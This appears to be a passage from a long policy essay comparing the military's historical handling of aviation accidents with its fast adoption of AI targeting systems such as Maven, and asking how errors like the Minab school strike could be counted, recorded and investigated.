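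Crew resource management training, which spread in the same period, teaches crews to share work, question one another and speak up when a senior officer is wrong. Dunn's operations officer had reprimanded him for speaking up in this way on the flight to the wrong island. The Air Force required the training for all aircrew from 1994, but staff cuts delayed it and fighter units adopted it late. The Air Force's accident rate had first fallen below 2 in 1983, so this training cannot explain much of the earlier improvement.

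The Army tried something simpler after a rise in OH-58 helicopter accidents, many of which happened at night and involved human error. It began to score the risk of each night mission before takeoff and advise crews on how to reduce it. The Army credits this for the fall in OH-58 accidents that followed, but some improvement was likely anyway after an unusually bad run.

### Investigators who answered to the command

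Each service chose its investigators differently. The Army sent at least two from its safety center to every Class A accident, and one of them led the board. In the Navy, the organization responsible for the aircraft appointed the board. The Navy's safety center sent a professional investigator to about three-quarters of Class A accidents, but the investigator had no vote.

The Air Force had the weakest arrangement. Until October 1995, the regional command that owned the crashed aircraft usually appointed the board and picked most of the members from its own units. The regional commander could then change the wording of the report, and Beusse said no record of the original would exist.

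Some of the Air Force's own safety officials thought this had done damage. Brigadier General Tom Hall, its director of aerospace safety, wrote to the chief of staff in 1991 that he had seen commands manipulate the cost and classification of accidents to improve their statistics. He also described "punishments of board members for unpopular findings", according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Critics Say Military Flight Safety Statistics Are Not Yet Airworthy*.

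If Hall was right, the Class A rate understated serious accidents. A command could keep a damaged aircraft below the threshold by underestimating the repair cost, but it could hardly hide a wrecked one that way. Since the rate of destroyed aircraft also fell by more than half, manipulation cannot account for most of the improvement. Weak investigations could still have slowed the improvement by leaving causes within the command unrecorded.

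The Air Force changed its investigation rules after a review panel reported in September 1995. The head of a major command now had to appoint the board personally, and a safety center representative got a vote. A commander could add comments or order more investigation, but could no longer rewrite the findings. The panel rejected an independent body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates civilian crashes, because it thought outsiders second-guessing commanders could harm combat readiness. Brigadier General Orin Godsey, the Air Force's chief of safety, also argued that a commander who appointed the team would be more likely to accept its advice.

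Godsey's argument has some force, since a finding prevents no crashes until a commander acts on it. It is weaker when the commander's own decisions helped cause the crash. In 1994, GAO had criticized the Navy's boards for the same lack of independence, and by early 1996 the Navy had done nothing about it.

### The Predator

The Predator drone repeated much of the early jets' history in about ten years. A crew on the ground flew the slow propeller aircraft using its cameras. It first flew in 1994, and the American military sent it to the Balkans the following year. In 2001 the Pentagon's test office judged it unsuitable for operations. The war in Afghanistan began that autumn, and commanders wanted as many Predators as they could get, now armed with missiles.

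In 2001 the Predator had a Class A accident rate of 53 per 100,000 flight hours, by the Air Force Safety Center's count, which was about the rate for all American naval aviation in 1953. The Predator flew only about 7,600 hours that year, so the rate reflects just four accidents, and one more or fewer would have changed it by 13. Over the five fiscal years to 2005, the Air Force lost 14.2 Predators per 100,000 hours, compared with 3.0 for the U-2, itself a difficult aircraft.

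Several things went wrong, often together:

- **Links.** A crew in Nevada controlled the aircraft over a satellite link with a delay of a second or more, which is too long for landing. A second crew near the runway therefore flew the takeoff and landing by direct radio, and each handover was a chance for a mistake. If the link failed, the aircraft flew a preset route, and it could crash if nobody regained contact.
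- **Controls.** The pilot could not feel the aircraft move or hear the engine, and saw the runway through a narrow camera view. Some controls also invited mix-ups. In April 2006 a civilian pilot flying a larger version of the Predator along the Mexican border moved from one console to another after the first locked up. The same lever worked the camera on one console and the engine on the other, and he shut off the fuel by accident.
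- **Crews.** The Air Force needed crews faster than it could train them. Many were pilots from other aircraft, whose feel for flying was of little use at a console.
- **Weather.** The Predator was light, with long thin wings, so ice and strong winds could bring it down.

The border crash resembled the errors Fitts and Jones had studied sixty years earlier, when pilots reached for the wrong lever. The designers of the Predator's new kind of cockpit had not applied what the Air Force already knew about older ones.

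By 2010 the Predator was flying about 202,000 hours a year at a Class A rate of 3.5. Since 2001 its annual flying hours had risen nearly 27-fold, while its accidents had risen only from four to seven a year. Its accident rate fell fifteenfold in those nine years, compared with about sevenfold for the F-8 Crusader in its first nine.

The Predator's destroyed rate fell by about 43 percent for each doubling of cumulative hours between 2002 and 2010. The best comparable figures were 34 percent for the F-86 and 18 percent for the F-100. The Predator's figure depends on the starting year, and 2002 came right after a very bad start.

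Sources give different reasons why the rate fell. Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* (2018) reports that rates for the Predator, the larger Reaper and the high-altitude Global Hawk were high at first, then fell sharply as operators gained experience. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Safer Every Day*, an engineer at the Air Force Safety Center credits "design and system re-engineering". The Air Force protected some aircraft against ice, gave the Reaper more backup systems, and began to train pilots who would fly only drones. Both explanations can be right, as Kamins's study of jet fighters suggests, because engineers learned from the crashes what to redesign.

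A Predator commander named Montgomery told reporters that it was "unfair" to call the accident rate high, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. His aircraft were flying about ten times as many hours as a typical F-16 wing, and he pointed out that their accident rate was falling faster than the F-16's had. The faster decline is a good argument, but the extra flying explains only the number of crashes, not a high rate, which already takes flying hours into account. If anything, the rate made the Predator look better, because the aircraft could stay up for most of a day and so made few landings for each hour flown.

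Accidents destroyed 117 Predators in all. A manned aircraft with the Predator's 2001 accident rate of 53 would have killed crews and brought pressure to ground it. The Predator had nobody aboard, so the Air Force could keep flying it and learn from the wrecks, losing mostly money.

### The drones that no longer count

The Defense Department sorts its drones into five groups by weight, height and speed. Destroying a drone in the lowest three groups, which cover drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, no longer makes an accident Class A unless the accident also meets one of the other tests, such as the money threshold.

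The rule is practical because troops lose small drones constantly, and counting each one like a fighter would make the Class A rate meaningless. But it also moves these losses to where the military's records are weakest. In the years the 2020 commission studied, a $30,000 drone would have been a Class D loss, and the commission left Class D out of its analysis because the services reported it so inconsistently. A service that crashed 1,000 such drones in a year would lose $30 million without reporting a Class A mishap.

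A fault that keeps bringing down the same drone model, including one that now carries AI software, could therefore go unnoticed outside the units that fly it. The Predator's improvement is known only because the Air Force recorded each loss and the hours flown. Without both figures, nobody can tell whether a small drone model is getting safer.

### A rise, and how large it is

The commission found that the Class A rate for all services averaged 1.33 in fiscal 2013–2018, slightly below the 1.41 of the previous six years. But the Marine Corps rate rose from 2.43 to 3.30, and the Navy rate from 1.15 to 1.34. The clearest rise was in the Class C rate, which went from 19.45 to 23.37. Class C accidents are those with damage between $50,000 and $500,000 or an injury that kept someone off work. Many happened on the ground, when inexperienced mechanics mishandled an aircraft without enough supervision.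 The commission feared that more serious accidents would follow, and in 2019 the Class A rate reached 1.82.

| Fiscal year | Class A rate, all services |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.21 |
| 2016 | 1.13 |
| 2018 | 1.55 |
| 2019 | 1.82 |
| 2020 | 1.30 |
| 2024 (first ten months) | 2.02 |

*Figures for 2013–2019 from the National Commission on Military Aviation Safety, and for 2020 and 2024 from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren.*

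The widely quoted "55 percent" is the rise from 1.30 to 2.02, which *Warren Releases New Pentagon Data on Military Aviation Accidents* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025) dates to 2020–2024. *Rise in Military Crashes, Deaths Warrants Additional Scrutiny* (AviationPros, 2025) wrongly places it in the 2025 budget year. The Pentagon's figures stop on July 31, 2024, ten months into the fiscal year, according to *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (Toropin and Kessler, 2025).

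Starting from 2020 also makes the rise look steeper, because the rate was low that year and high in the years before and after. The 2024 rate was only about 11 percent higher than the 2019 rate. The real increase has been slower and dates from the mid-2010s, when the rate was between 1.1 and 1.4.

The Marine Corps figure looks doubtful. The Washington Examiner's *Elizabeth Warren demands answers after uptick in lethal military aircraft crashes* reports Pentagon data showing a Marine rate of 1.33 in 2020 and 3.91 in 2024. At the pace the Marines flew in 2025, a rate of 3.91 over ten months would mean about seven accidents. Naval Safety Command (2026) lists only three for all of fiscal 2024, the same as in 2020. The two offices may have counted different things, or early damage estimates may have come down.

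The Navy's counts also changed. The first tally for fiscal 2025 gave it 14 Class A aviation mishaps, up from eight, and Task & Purpose reported six for the Marine Corps. By August 2026 the Safety Command had revised these to 12 for the Navy, a rate of 1.60, and five for the Marines. Four of the Navy's accidents appeared to have happened during the carrier Truman's combat deployment in the Red Sea, including one in which an American cruiser shot down a fighter by mistake. Another fighter slid off the Truman while the ship was turning to avoid a missile, but the Navy recorded this as a combat loss, not an accident.

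*Navy Class A Aviation Mishaps Reach Decade High* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the Navy had 16 Class A accidents in fiscal 2026, the most since 2014. Two involved drones. At the Navy's ten-year average rate of 1.31 per 100,000 flying hours, chance alone would produce 16 or more accidents in about one year in 30, assuming about 730,000 flying hours a year.

The Air Force, by contrast, went from its highest flight accident rate in a decade in 2024 to its fewest Class A mishaps in a decade in 2025. By late May 2026 it had recorded 11, its lowest rate of the 2020s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*. The magazine counts 14 Air Force aircraft destroyed in 2026 by then and links the total to the war in Iran, so it probably includes combat losses. Across all the services, Class A mishaps fell from 54 in 2024 to 39 in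 2025, but by late July 2026 severe accidents outside combat had already passed the 2025 total (Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Severe non-combat military aviation ‘mishaps’ up from 2025, data shows*).

### The collision near Washington

The deadliest accident of these years happened in the United States in peacetime. In January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft.

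The Army's own report, finished in May 2026, blamed several systemic failures. *US Army report cites systematic failures in 2025 helicopter and jet collision* (Shepardson, 2026) says the report treated two broken radio transmissions as the key factor, because they left the helicopter crew without critical details from air traffic control. Toropin and Kessler add a faulty altimeter, problems with the pilot's night-vision goggles, and the failure of the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates civilian flying, to act on warnings about helicopters around the airport.

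Safety centers exist to make sure that someone acts on warnings. In this case, one organization received the warnings and another flew the helicopter, and no military safety center could order a change to civilian airspace.

### Which safeguards weakened

The commission asked thousands of pilots and mechanics what would cause the next accident. Their recurring answers included too few flying hours, weak training, extra duties and a relentless pace of operations. One Air Force officer described an instructor pilot who was trying to get a forklift license. A unit at a Marine base was reusing disposable $5 filters because the money for new ones had gone elsewhere.

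Training seems to have weakened most. New pilots and mechanics were reaching their units without basic skills, so the units had to teach them, a problem the replacement air groups had solved in 1958. The services had also replaced flying hours with hours in simulators that were often outdated or broken. Experienced people were leaving, and in September 2026 the Air Force was still 2,407 pilots short (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force on track to graduate 1,500 new pilots this fiscal year*).

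The services had also become worse at learning from small accidents. Safety officials thought these Class C accidents were potentially the best warning of serious ones, and airlines track similar accidents closely, but military investigators filled in the reports inconsistently and often left them incomplete. The commission proposed a Joint Safety Council to set common standards, and Congress created one in 2022. But the council did not give lawmakers the safety investigation reports, which the services keep from Congress and the public. Warren and Senator Dan Sullivan secured language in the 2026 defense bill requiring summaries of those reports.

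In a 1998 follow-up, GAO reported that safety officials had not identified the pace of operations or a lack of spare parts as a cause of any recent Class A flight mishap. Twenty years later, crews repeatedly told the commission that the pace of operations was a cause of accidents. Conditions may have worsened, but accident reports are also poor at detecting a cause that tires everyone a little. The commission's evidence may overstate the problem, because people who feel overworked are likely to blame overwork for accidents.

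Pentagon officials and the commission also blamed stopgap budgets, which Congress had used to start 13 of the previous 18 fiscal years. The commission admitted that little empirical research supported this. Stopgap budgets also affect all the services, so they don't easily explain why the Navy's record worsened in 2025 while the Air Force's improved. The Navy's long combat deployments fit that difference better.

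The Air Force went from its worst year in a decade to its best, but training and maintenance do not collapse and recover within a year. Neither year is therefore strong evidence of a change in safeguards. The slow rise in minor accidents between 2013 and 2018 is better evidence that safeguards had weakened, because it rests on more than 5,000 cases.

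## Fast adoption of AI by armed forces, 2023–2026

On February 28, 2026, the first day of its war with Iran, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets. Planners used the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources, suggests targets and helps choose weapons. Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and perhaps 80,000 a year later. Armed forces are adopting AI because they fear a rival will do so first, and much the same fear put unfinished jets on carriers in the early 1950s.

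Armed forces use AI in several ways. Maven is a decision-support system, which recommends or ranks options for a person who decides. Some drones carry software that recognizes a target in the camera picture and steers toward it, usually after a pilot has chosen it. A drone that picks its own targets after launch is an autonomous weapon. Headquarters staff also use general language models, the kind behind public chatbots, to summarize reports, draft plans and write software.

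### Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the system works now. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around a possible target in live video, and an analyst checks the label. The user then selects the target on a map. The software ranks the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and the user orders the strike and watches the result. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine separate systems. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

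The clearest evidence that Maven saves time comes from exercises the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. About 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But an exercise puts no real civilians at risk, so it is a poor test of how often a faster cell picks the wrong building.

Palantir, the contractor that builds Maven, later added Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Accounts of what Claude does differ. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used it through Maven to generate and prioritize the first day's targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it as an add-on that helps staff work with Maven's other parts and does not recommend targets directly. Claude's role matters because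 a vision model may mistake a bus for a missile launcher, while a language model may write a convincing paragraph about a launcher that does not exist.

Maven is one of many projects. The Defense Department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher.

### Ukraine, Israel and China

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot just before impact. Ukrainian companies therefore developed software that keeps the drone on a target the pilot has already marked. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that such automation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 were equipped with AI.

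Israel's best-known systems suggest targets. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Lavender system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said they often approved a name in about 20 seconds, though they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. If that error rate held for the whole list, up to about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence.

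China has not fought a major war since 1979, and much less is known about what its forces use. Reuters reported in 2025 that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a vehicle that used an AI model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and could do combat-support work by itself at 50 kilometers an hour. The display gives little indication of how many such vehicles are in service.

### The January 2026 strategy

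Seven weeks before the war with Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the American forces to become "AI-first". His memo, issued by the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, makes speed a measure of success. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) must report monthly on how fast it deploys AI in seven "pace-setting projects", including drone swarms and software agents for planning strikes. It must also get the latest commercial models to the forces within 30 days of their public release. Future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use a system and on its "mission impact".

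Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with rules on contracting, hiring and data sharing. He set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not written into law. In a speech that month he said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He told officials in his memo that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, a word AI researchers use for how far a system does what its makers or users intend.

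The board cannot waive the independent operational testing that Congress requires for major weapons. But Hegseth had already cut the office that oversees this testing and that judged the Predator drone unsuitable in 2001. In May 2025 he ordered its staff reduced to 46 people, about half the previous number, and ended its contractor support, saying that a review had found redundant work.

He also wanted AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic is fighting the label in court. On May 1 the department raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, so it now has many more models to evaluate.

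On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to bring together the services' scattered drone programs. Its mission is to work with industry to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the planners want to name a commander by January 7 and have the command operating by October 1, 2027. Congress has to authorize a new command of this kind, though the planners wrote that Hegseth could delegate the powers he already has if it does not act. The milestones Vincent lists include career fields for robotics specialists and talks with Congress about buying authority, but none covers testing or accident reporting.

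### The case for speed

A force that adopts a useful weapon late, even after careful testing, can lose battles and soldiers to one that adopted it early. Rubel defended the Navy's early jets on these grounds. The argument may be stronger for AI because the software changes quickly. If a new model makes fewer mistakes but takes a year to evaluate, troops spend that year using the old one.

Some faults appear only in use, because no test range can reproduce everything an enemy will do to jam or deceive a drone. The Predator, for example, became much safer as crews and engineers learned from its crashes.

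The older way of choosing targets is not safe either. In 1999, long before Maven, American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of outdated maps and databases. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, told a conference that people and machines each make mistakes on their own and that a good team of the two could make fewer (Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (2026)). If he is right, delaying adoption would also lead to civilian deaths.

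So far there is little evidence that AI targeting reduces civilian harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, examines the first American experiments with AI targeting, in Somalia. Civilian harm rose after the military introduced the Maven software, and Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced it. The rise does not prove that Maven caused the harm, since the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017.

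Armed forces can learn from their mistakes with AI only if someone notices them, which weakens the argument from learning. A drone pilot usually knows within seconds whether the drone hit, but a planner who has picked the wrong building sees it destroyed, as he expected, and may not find out for weeks that it was the wrong one. The Air Force counted the Predator's losses, but Hegseth's memo calls for measures of speed, use and mission impact and does not mention counting errors.

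### GAO's review of ten projects

The department already had guidelines for AI when Hegseth wrote his memo. A 2021 memo set out six tenets of "Responsible AI", including oversight, verification and monitoring after deployment, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks. Congress asked GAO to check on progress, and GAO published its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, on October 14, 2026.

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including all the armed services, the Special Operations Command and several agencies, and asked each about one AI project. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before the new strategy, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

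| Question about the project | Answers from ten officials |
|---|---|
| Has the office set up, or begun to set up, an oversight body? | 9 yes |
| Will someone continuously monitor the system's output in use? | 7 yes, 3 don't know |
| Has the office identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Do any of the requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | 4 no |

*Figures from EconoTimes.*

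The four officials who had not identified risks may be more worrying than the six who had, because every system has some. The three who did not know about monitoring are more troubling, since a model can work well in trials and badly on new data. But some of the projects were at an early stage, and GAO warned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department.

A Marine Corps office said the Responsible AI tools did not work on classified networks, and an Air Force office said companies would not reveal enough about how their models worked, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

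The CDAO's Responsible AI division, which was supposed to help, had filled three of its ten posts and did not expect to fill the rest. The council where the services share problems did not meet from late 2024 to August 2025. Officials from four components told GAO that they had run into difficulties in those months that the council could have helped with. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks were unfinished.

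GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and act on the staffing. The department agreed by email but had done neither eight days after the report appeared, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets came in a memo, which does not bind offices the way a department instruction would.

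### Operation Epic Fury

The campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, was the largest test of AI targeting so far. American forces struck about 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, while Kane and Chaudhry say the pace was more than double that of the opening phase in Iraq in 2003. The smaller figure compares two real campaigns, so it is probably the better guide to what changed in practice, though Maven was only one of many differences between the two wars.

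The Pentagon told Breaking Defense that peak use of Maven's language models rose 4,425 percent, or about 45-fold, to some 20 billion tokens a day. (Tokens are the word fragments a language model reads and writes.) Spread over 80,000 users, that would be 250,000 each, about what one heavy user gets through when writing software with AI. The figure shows how much staff relied on the models during the war, but not how often the answers were right.

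Hegseth's strategy contributed little to this. The Pentagon had been building Maven for nearly nine years, and Army staff had practiced with it in repeated exercises. A model that reaches a headquarters 30 days after release will not have been prepared in this way.

On the first day, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and killed about 175 people, most of them students. According to the Pentagon's preliminary findings, which The New York Times reported and Defense One summarizes, the building once belonged to the Iranian military base next door, but a fence went up between them some time between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change and still listed the school as a military building, and Central Command did not catch the error.

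Defense One concludes that Maven let planners choose targets faster than they could check them. That is plausible but unproven. None of these accounts establishes whether Maven recommended the school. Planners usually prepare first-day targets before a war starts, so they may have had weeks to check this one. The database entry had also been wrong for about ten years, and a staff using older methods could have made the same mistake. Speed may have contributed indirectly, because a headquarters that strikes 1,000 targets in a day works much further down its list, where it reaches more entries that nobody has checked recently.

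Drawing on the campaign, Kane and Chaudhry argue that the department has not built the staff and test facilities to evaluate what it fields, though they support removing the old barriers and call the change long overdue. Older military AI did one task and stayed fixed, so a single round of testing could be enough, but language models do many tasks and change every few months. Users who do not know where a model fails may trust it too much, especially when it gives exact coordinates for a wrong target, or they may stop trusting it and work around it, which would defeat the purpose of the 30-day rule.

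They support this with a benchmark called HalluLens, on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Those rates probably do not apply to Maven, because the benchmark dates from early 2025 and tests what a model remembers, while Maven's models mostly work from documents and data that staff supply. But nobody has published an error rate for Maven, so outsiders have no better number.

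Their strongest evidence is about the strategy itself. The department had promised to demonstrate its pace-setting projects by July 2026, but it missed the deadline and, as of mid-August, had said nothing about their progress. A presidential memorandum in June repeated the 30-day rule and called for reliable, controllable AI, but it named no office to ensure this and provided no money for the work.

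### Accidents with drone boats

Other failures of 2025 looked more like the accidents of the jet age. In August, Reuters reported that two unmanned boats had collided during a Navy test off California. One had stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, the other ran into its side and vaulted over its deck. A few weeks earlier, an unmanned boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. He survived. Reuters attributed both accidents to a mixture of software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' systems and the software that steered them. The Pentagon unit that had bought the technology paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

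The Wall Street Journal described a May 2025 exercise in which more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's software stopped responding to commands. Anduril answered that failures are a normal part of testing. It has a point, since it is much better for a boat to stall in a trial than in battle. But the public learned about these failures mainly from journalists and leaked material, and a rival company's engineers might have learned of them the same way.

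### Who investigates, and who keeps the records

The military opened an inquiry into the Minab strike in March 2026 and interviewed service members who had taken part. By July it had not released the results and had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. In November, *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, by the law professors Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), still relied on the available evidence to judge whether the strike had broken the laws of war.

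Nine days after the strike, the deputy defense secretary ordered that Maven become a permanent program with its own budget line. Brian Hudson argues in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public accounting after grave harm to civilians.

When a military drone crashes in training, the service's safety center may record it as a mishap. A missile that works properly but hits the wrong building is not a mishap, because nothing broke. Such strikes fell under a separate program to reduce civilian harm, which the Pentagon began in 2022 and ended in 2025 (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). Central Command's team for this work shrank from ten people to one (Zhang, 2026, *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*).

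No office appears to collect the errors of military AI from all the services, although a classified one could exist. The Responsible AI council comes closest, but it is a forum for discussion and still had no charter in October. One branch of the CDAO plans to gather lessons from the department's Responsible AI tools and practices. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a separate report from April, found that Defense Department policy did not require officials to collect lessons from buying AI. If the CDAO did start recording errors, it would also be reporting every month on how fast it was deploying the same systems.

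## Would safety centers and incident reporting work for battlefield AI?

Conditions that already existed helped the military services learn from jet accidents. Crashes were hard to miss, and the services already logged flying hours, so they could calculate accident rates. Wreckage usually survived for investigators to examine. Aircraft of one type were nearly identical, so a lesson from one crash applied to the rest of them. Each service also lost its own aircraft and crews when it made mistakes, which gave its leaders a reason to look for the causes.

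Military AI meets these conditions unevenly. A safety center could treat an unmanned boat ramming another boat like an aircraft crash, but software that recommends the wrong building as a target is a much harder case.

| What helped with jets | Unmanned vehicles that use AI | Software that recommends targets |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents were obvious | Mostly true, though a drone may vanish without explanation | Often false, because the wrong building blows up as planned |
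| The services counted flying hours | They could count hours or launches | They count use, but apparently not errors |
| Wreckage survived | Sometimes, but it may lie in enemy territory | Evidence survives only if someone kept records |
| One lesson fit every aircraft of a type | True for vehicles with the same software | Partly true, since the fault may lie in the data or the users |
| The service bore the loss | True, though it rarely loses people | Civilians bear most of it |

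### Errors that nobody notices

The world learned of the Minab school strike because so many children died. If the building had been an empty warehouse, planners would probably have counted the strike as a success.

According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American news reports, US intelligence analysts saw in 2019 that the site had changed and the target entry was outdated. They recorded this in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Navy had the same problem in 1950, when some lessons never left the squadron that learned them. An incident database would have it too if planners could not see the entries while choosing targets.

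Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). However, the military had not officially acknowledged responsibility for the strike. It can still pass the lesson to other headquarters in secret, but it cannot easily explain what went wrong to them or to its own junior staff.

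People outside the military will often know about an error first. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared incident reporting in nine American fields where mistakes can kill, including nuclear power, medicine and aviation. They recommend collecting reports from everyone likely to have information. One study they cite estimated that the civil aviation authorities learned of 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, with at least ten smaller reporting systems supplementing the main one.

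After an airstrike, the people who know what happened are residents, doctors, journalists and monitoring groups, so a system open only to troops and contractors would miss their reports. But the enemy could send false reports to an open system, so investigators would have to check each one against the military's own strike records.

### What to count instead of flying hours

Hours of use are a poor unit for software accident rates, because a headquarters may run the same language model to tidy up emails and to choose targets, and an error in choosing targets matters far more. Counting tokens has the same defect. A better unit is the decision, meaning one target recommendation that a person accepted or rejected, or one attack by a drone after launch.

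The Pentagon has not been counting this way, as far as outsiders can tell. A June 2025 report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) found no sign of department-wide measures of how accurate military algorithms were. Since Hegseth's strategy rewards systems that many people use, the Pentagon may soon know how much its systems are used without knowing how often they make errors.

Even with good counts, showing that a rare error is rare takes a great deal of use. Suppose a system makes a serious error once in every 10,000 uses on average. The chance of seeing no error in *n* uses is 0.9999ⁿ, and that chance drops to 5 percent when

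n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

It takes about 30,000 uses without an error to show, with 95 percent confidence, that errors are rarer than 1 in 10,000. As a rule of thumb, the number of error-free uses required is three divided by the error rate to be ruled out. If one error occurs, the total needed rises to about 47,000.

If someone had rechecked all of the roughly 13,000 targets that American forces struck in 38 days in Iran and found no mistakes, this would show only that errors were rarer than about 1 in 4,300. Striking 30,000 targets at that pace would take 88 days. If a new model arrived every 30 days, each version would be used on about 10,000 targets before the count started again.

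These figures are optimistic because they are right only if checkers catch every error and errors are independent. If checkers catch only half the errors, the 30,000 becomes 60,000. Errors can also cluster. One outdated database can produce a dozen wrong targets in a day and none for the rest of the month, so 30,000 uses may contain much less information than 30,000 independent ones would.

High error rates are much easier to detect. If Israel's Lavender list was wrong as often as the officers said, a random check of 100 names would find about ten mistakes. I would therefore start with random audits, in which analysts who had no part in a strike recheck the target using new images. An audit of 300 targets that found no errors would show that errors were rarer than 1 in 100. Up to 130 of 13,000 targets could still be wrong, but that is far better than having no estimate.

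Measuring improvement takes larger samples. Suppose an update cuts a system's errors from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. Auditors would need to check about 4,700 uses of each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the change.

### Records instead of wreckage

A crashed aircraft leaves wreckage to examine even if nobody planned for an investigation, but investigators can examine a wrong AI recommendation only if somebody recorded the input data, the exact model version, what appeared on the user's screen and what the user did next.

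Storage is a minor obstacle, at least for text. At their wartime peak, Maven's language models handled 20 billion tokens a day, or roughly 80 gigabytes of text, which would fit on a laptop. Video takes far more room. Record-keeping is more likely to fail because nobody makes it a priority. West Germany took 13 years to fit the first flight data recorders its Starfighter investigators had asked for.

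If investigators had the model and data behind a bad recommendation, they could rerun the model a thousand times, changing one input at a time to find the cause. Investigators in the 1950s couldn't do that with a crashed F-100. But the vendor may have replaced that version of the model by then, so contracts would have to require companies to preserve each version the military has used.

The records must cover more than the model. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to 凤凰网. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it. If both accounts are right, the software may have worked as designed while each side relied on the other to check the data. In that case, an investigation that looked only for a software fault would find nothing.

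*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, overstates the findings in its headline. Officials cited by Bloomberg said overreliance on AI was one of several causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts.

Vendors also control much of the evidence, as an Air Force office complained to GAO. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defense bill for fiscal 2027 would require contractors to justify any restrictions on technical data. If that rule covers AI models, investigators could use it to get the records they need.

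One repair design could fix a whole fleet of jets, and this advantage is in some ways stronger for software. The Air Force had to fit a new tail to each F-100, whereas a software correction can reach every copy overnight. But a bad update can reach every headquarters just as quickly. Retraining a language model to remove one error may also introduce others, so a corrected model needs testing again.

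### Losses that fall on other people

In the 1950s the services bore the losses from their own accidents, and they still took most of a decade to act. An attacker that hits the wrong target wastes a missile, leaves the real target standing and may lose public support. Commanders therefore have some reason to care about these mistakes, but the losses are easier to deny than a missing squadron.

If an AI system kills allied troops, their government can demand an inquiry and withhold cooperation until it gets one. Civilians in an enemy country have no such leverage, which is the main reason not to expect the military to build an AI safety center unprompted. Congress would probably have to require one.

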